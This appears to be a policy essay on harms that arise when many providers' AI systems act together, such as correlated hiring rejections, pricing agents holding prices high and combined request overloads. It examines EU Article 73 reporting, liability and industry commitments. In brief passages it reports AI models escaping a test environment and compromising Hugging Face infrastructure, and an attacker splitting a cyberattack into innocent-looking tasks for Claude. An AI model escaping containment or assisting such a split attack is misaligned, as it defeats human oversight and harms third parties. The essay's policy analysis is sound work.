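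Missing providers distort totals more than other results. If B stays out, A and C report a total of 50 sales, and someone who assumes that B is average will estimate 75 for all three, when the real total is 120. If the platforms that join handle half of the AI advisers' trading, a cap meant to take effect at 20% of a normal day's volume won't do so until the advisers' real total is about 40%.

Counts of people who fail everywhere err in the other direction and are too high when a vendor's records are missing. If three vendors each reject 20% of people independently, all three reject 0.8%. With records from only two of them, 4% of people will seem to have been rejected everywhere. Comparing the observed rate with the rate expected by chance is still valid for the two vendors that joined, but it doesn't cover the third.

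The effective number of advisers is less affected when providers stay out. Kohli's formula would give about 1.7 instead of 2.0 if only the largest provider's clients were included. All these estimates become less accurate if the companies that stay out are those with something to hide.

### What companies exchange now

Abbe and colleagues expected financial firms to join voluntarily, and pointed to Markit, a company that a group of banks supported from 2001. The banks sent it their confidential prices for credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, and it supplied anonymised data to its customers. Markit shows that competitors will pool secrets when each needs the result for its own business, but also that pooling can carry a risk to competition. The European Commission later investigated whether Markit and several banks had kept exchanges out of the credit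 default swap market, and in 2016 Markit promised to license its indices on fair terms.

According to *SoK*, Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. The system is in real use, but one company runs it for its own customers, so rivals don't have to agree on anything.

The closest arrangement among AI providers seems to be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information can warn one company about an attack on another, but the agreement doesn't cover how their systems treated the same job applicant or what their agents did in the same market. No exchange of those records appears to be operating.

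## Who has to look, report and act

Rival companies don't seem to exchange these records voluntarily, so the law may have to require someone to look for cross-provider failures. At present it relies mostly on incident reports, in which a provider notices a harm, connects it to its own system and notifies an authority. Cross-provider failures tend to be missed at one of these steps.

The main example of a reporting duty is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement.

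### From harm to report

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. An employer that discovers this must inform the tool's provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours.

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It must also meet a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

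| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

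Four kinds of harm can make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

All the deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. When ten vendors' tools reject the same applicant, no vendor sees anything unusual, so no deadline starts.

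### Where each kind of failure drops out

| | Shared errors in hiring | Agents that keep prices high | Advisers that sell together | Combined overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system high-risk? | Yes | Not usually | Not usually | Not usually |
| Could one provider notice the harm? | No, it sees only its own rejections | Partly, but it doesn't know the competitive price | Partly, but not what its own sales set off | No, it sees only its own requests |
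| Did a system malfunction? | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Is the harm on the Act's list? | Only if it breaches rights law, for example on discrimination | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Would removing one system's contribution have prevented it? | Yes | Probably | Partly | Often not |

The last row reflects the causal test in the Commission's draft. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. A harm can have more than one cause under this test. If any one of the ten tools had accepted the applicant, the applicant would not have been rejected everywhere, so each wrong rejection counts as a cause.

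The test works badly when effects add up. In the earlier example of a public booking website, 20 providers' assistants each sent 600 more requests than usual, which took the total 2,000 over the site's capacity. If one provider had sent its usual number, the total would still have been 1,400 too high. Four providers would have had to cut back to prevent the outage, so no single provider's increase passes the test. Courts have faced this problem before, for instance when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Some courts ask instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage, and the Commission could adopt a similar test.

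For hiring, the list of harms is a bigger obstacle. If every tool rejects a person over a two-year career gap, that person has suffered no listed harm unless the rejections break the law, for instance because a disability caused the gap. Even then, the European Commission would require a report only if the infringement significantly interfered with fundamental rights on a large scale. A provider that assesses only its own system may conclude that its share of the harm is too small to report. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, for example, the disadvantage to older candidates was about three times as large across all ten models as in a typical single model.

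The two-day deadline has a similar limit. One way an infringement can count as widespread is by occurring in at least three EU countries at once, but the same operator must have committed it. Three vendors whose tools discriminated in the same way, each in a different country, would not meet this condition, although a single vendor whose tool discriminated in all three could.

Article 73 could still help with some shared errors, because it brings reports from different providers to the same authorities. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the article's aims. If three providers each reported that their tools marked down applicants with foreign degrees, an authority could spot the pattern. But each provider would first have to find a reportable fault in its own tool.

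### The criticism of January 2026

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes each incident involves one system and one event. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' survey. They want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and that harm can build up over many events. They also want it to include a way for users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers to report incidents, which the draft lacks.

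They are right about the draft's focus, though its causal test leaves more room for multiple causes than they suggest. Their proposed wording would help most when an agent does something unexpected. It would help less with two pricing agents that both keep their prices at $1.70, since each is doing what its deployer asked.

Guidance also can't extend the Act. Two of the main examples are German fuel pricing and the flash crash of 2010. Petrol pricing software and trading programs are generally not on the list of high-risk systems, so clearer guidance on Article 73 would still not make such events reportable. The disruption in 2010 is also hard to call irreversible, because most share prices recovered within about half an hour.

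Their example of harm that builds up is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attacker split the work into tasks that looked innocent and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out. This supports their point about single events, but it was not a cross-provider failure, because one provider's records were enough to reveal the attack.

### What applies now

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened its consultation on the draft in September 2025 and had still not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers then had only the draft to go by, and the critics had not received an answer.

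The dates are confusing too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The rules on classification, technical requirements and companies' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. But the Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty took effect, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date for most of the Act.

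Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Future of Privacy Forum doesn't list among the postponed parts, so it seems to apply already. But the rules defining the category of systems it covers don't apply yet, and a hiring vendor could argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027. The employer's duty to alert the vendor, which is the first step in the reporting chain, is also postponed until then.

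Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, recounts that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but warns that the Act may not cover future ones. The AI Office therefore knew which provider to ask in this case. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

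### What financial regulators can already do

Financial regulators can use trading records to follow a sequence of trades through many firms, without waiting for a firm to admit wrongdoing or first knowing which one is at fault. In the EU, investment firms must report each completed trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. In 2012, after the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers to build a joint record of share and option orders across the whole market.

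Exchanges can also stop trading. US exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of trading. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. The flash crash didn't trigger a halt because the thresholds were higher then.

An exchange can halt trading without finding a malfunction, identifying a culprit or proving causation, so halts suit harm that many systems cause together. But a halt doesn't change the systems. In the example of the five advisory systems, if the exchange had paused trading when the price reached $93, system B would still have sold as soon as trading resumed. A pause helps only if buyers arrive in the meantime or someone changes the rules.

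A halt also needs a frequently updated measure to trigger it. Share indices are updated every second, but nobody publishes even an hourly count of people whom every employer has rejected. A regulator would also struggle to use a halt against high prices, because if it suspended every pricing agent in a market, the people who took over might keep the same prices.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why another part of financial supervision may not fit AI agents. Regulators expect a firm to identify its risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. This assumes that people at the firm can foresee and control the risks. UK financial rules also hold named managers responsible.

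When a regulated firm uses an AI agent, other companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The company that trained the model knows some of its weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. The bank may not know the weaknesses, because its supplier may keep them confidential or may never have found them. Other risks appear only when components from several companies start working together. Reed and colleagues argue that in these circumstances, checking a firm's conduct afterwards is an ineffective way to manage risk. They would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible but also regulate its suppliers.

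Information about rivals' agents is even harder to get, because a bank can demand information from its own supplier in a contract but has no contract with a competitor's supplier. Reed and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing against rules that rely on each firm to manage its own risks. It is weaker against trade reporting and market-wide halts, which work even if no firm foresaw the problem.

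### One organisation, a shared rulebook or neither

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments of agents into three tiers to help work out who can act. The tiers are based on the minimum level of governance that the agents share.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process its claims | The organisation, which controls every agent |
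| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade in one marketplace | The companies together, under rules they have agreed |
| Open environments | Agents meet strangers on the public internet | Nobody alone; it takes shared standards, public infrastructure and collective action |

A cross-provider failure can occur even in the first tier, for example if an insurer's claims agents run on models from three providers and all misread the same form. But the insurer has all the logs and can fix the problem itself. In the second tier, no single company has all the logs or can fix the problem alone, and the companies may not want the same outcome. One example is sellers' agents that keep prices high on a marketplace. The overloads at Wikidata and curl belong in the third tier, where the organisation that suffers the harm often can't tell who sent the requests.

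Reid and colleagues leave policy recommendations to others, but their tiers suggest one. An organisation can sometimes bring agents from the open internet under a shared rulebook by giving better access to those that identify themselves and follow the rules. Wikimedia took a small step in this direction by setting higher limits for identified senders, though the change disrupted some volunteers' tools.

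The framework covers only interacting agents based on language models, so it leaves out cases such as two hiring tools that reject the same person without interacting. The employers using those tools have no shared rules to follow, and neither would see a reason to write any.

### Who is responsible if every system behaved acceptably?

One answer is to make deployers liable for the harm. They choose the system, write its instructions and decide what data it receives, and small changes in these had large effects on prices in the simulated markets. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

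But the law doesn't settle who pays when several companies' systems are involved, as Srinivasan points out in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. If one company's agent hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, older legal ideas become hard to apply. Product law on component parts assumes that the manufacturer chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its staff depends on someone having authorised the work. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable but need evidence of what each contributed.

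Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every hand-off between agents, including the instructions, the output and the company that built each agent. Legislators would also have to decide who pays damages. They could let the victim recover everything from any one company, divide the damages by fault, or presume that the builder of the agent that started the chain is mainly responsible. These measures would help with chains of agents, but not with rival pricing agents or advisory systems, which hand nothing to each other.

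Dividing the damages is hard even with perfect records. In the example of the five advisory systems, the automatic sales took $10 off the share price. Without A's sale, none of the others would have sold, so A's sale made a difference of $10. By the same reasoning, B's made a difference of $8, C's $6, D's $4 and E's $2. These differences add up to $30, three times the actual fall from the sales. A court could scale the amounts down proportionally, making A's side pay a third of the damages, or charge each side a fifth. Neither seems clearly fair, since A sold first only because its clients had agreed to the lowest limit.

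The best objection to deployer liability is that it would treat the same conduct differently depending on whether a person or an AI agent did it. A shopkeeper who sees a rival charging $1.70 and decides not to undercut that price normally breaks no law. If a shop owed damages because its agent did the same for the same reason, the shop would also have to know the competitive price to avoid liability, and it usually can't.

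Another option is to put duties on marketplaces, which see every price, can run experiments and can suspend an agent within minutes. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales may gain from high prices. In the standard simulated market, a 10% commission would bring in about $13.89 per 100 customers at the competitive price and $14.77 if both sellers charged $1.70, or 6% more. A marketplace also has to attract sellers, who would rather not have it investigate their margins. So a duty to monitor would probably need outside checks. Marketplace duties would not help with hiring, where applicants deal with employers one by one.

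A public monitoring body wouldn't have this conflict of interest. It could require vendors to supply records, run the same tests on many systems and compare markets. It might build up a dangerous store of personal data, though the cryptographic methods for combining records could reduce that risk. A more serious problem is that it might find a harmful pattern and have no power to change it, because no company had broken a rule.

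Competition law has a partial answer. The UK's competition authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law, and Germany gave its own authority a similar power in 2023. Such an authority could, for example, order a marketplace to delay the price data that sellers' agents receive. These powers cover competition, not discrimination or people whom every employer rejects. If they were extended to those harms, a company could follow every rule and still be ordered to change its system, which would be hard on businesses that want legal certainty.

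Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose taking reports from outsiders, which requires fewer resources. Job applicants could report their results from every employer they applied to, and a researcher may be the first to notice that several tools fail the same test cases. A whistleblower might know that a provider had seen signs of trouble and ignored them.

Most affected people, however, can't tell a cross-provider failure from bad luck. An open channel could also fill with reports that AI tools helped to write, as happened at curl, and an authority that investigated each report separately would miss the pattern. The authority would do better to ask everyone for the same few facts, such as where they applied, when and with what result, and look for employers or tools that keep appearing together. People with a grievance would still be overrepresented, so the authority could use the reports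 to decide which records to demand, but not to estimate how common the problem is.

A body with the power to demand records looks most useful for shared errors in hiring, since nobody else can link the results. Marketplaces should probably monitor prices day to day, with a competition authority checking their work. Deployer liability makes most sense where a deployer ignored a warning, because it knew about the harm and could have acted.

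### Promises made in 2026

AI companies also made two sets of voluntary commitments in late 2026. Under September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for all AI), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. In November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

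Neither commitment, as these reports describe it, clearly covers a harm that no single signatory caused. An auditor hired by one company will normally examine only that company's systems and records, so all six companies could pass their audits while their models made the same mistakes. A shared alert depends on a company noticing a serious incident, and Article 73 fails at the same step. The vendors of hiring tools, shops and investment platforms that use these companies' models hold much of the evidence, but they are not among the Accord's six signatories.

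The Accord could still become more useful. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they could require each auditor to run a common set of test cases and publish which ones the model failed. Anyone could then count the cases failed by all six companies' models, or by as many of them as the auditors could test. Chen's test of 67 models suggests that the fees for running the models would be trivial. No company would have to show its customers' records to a rival.
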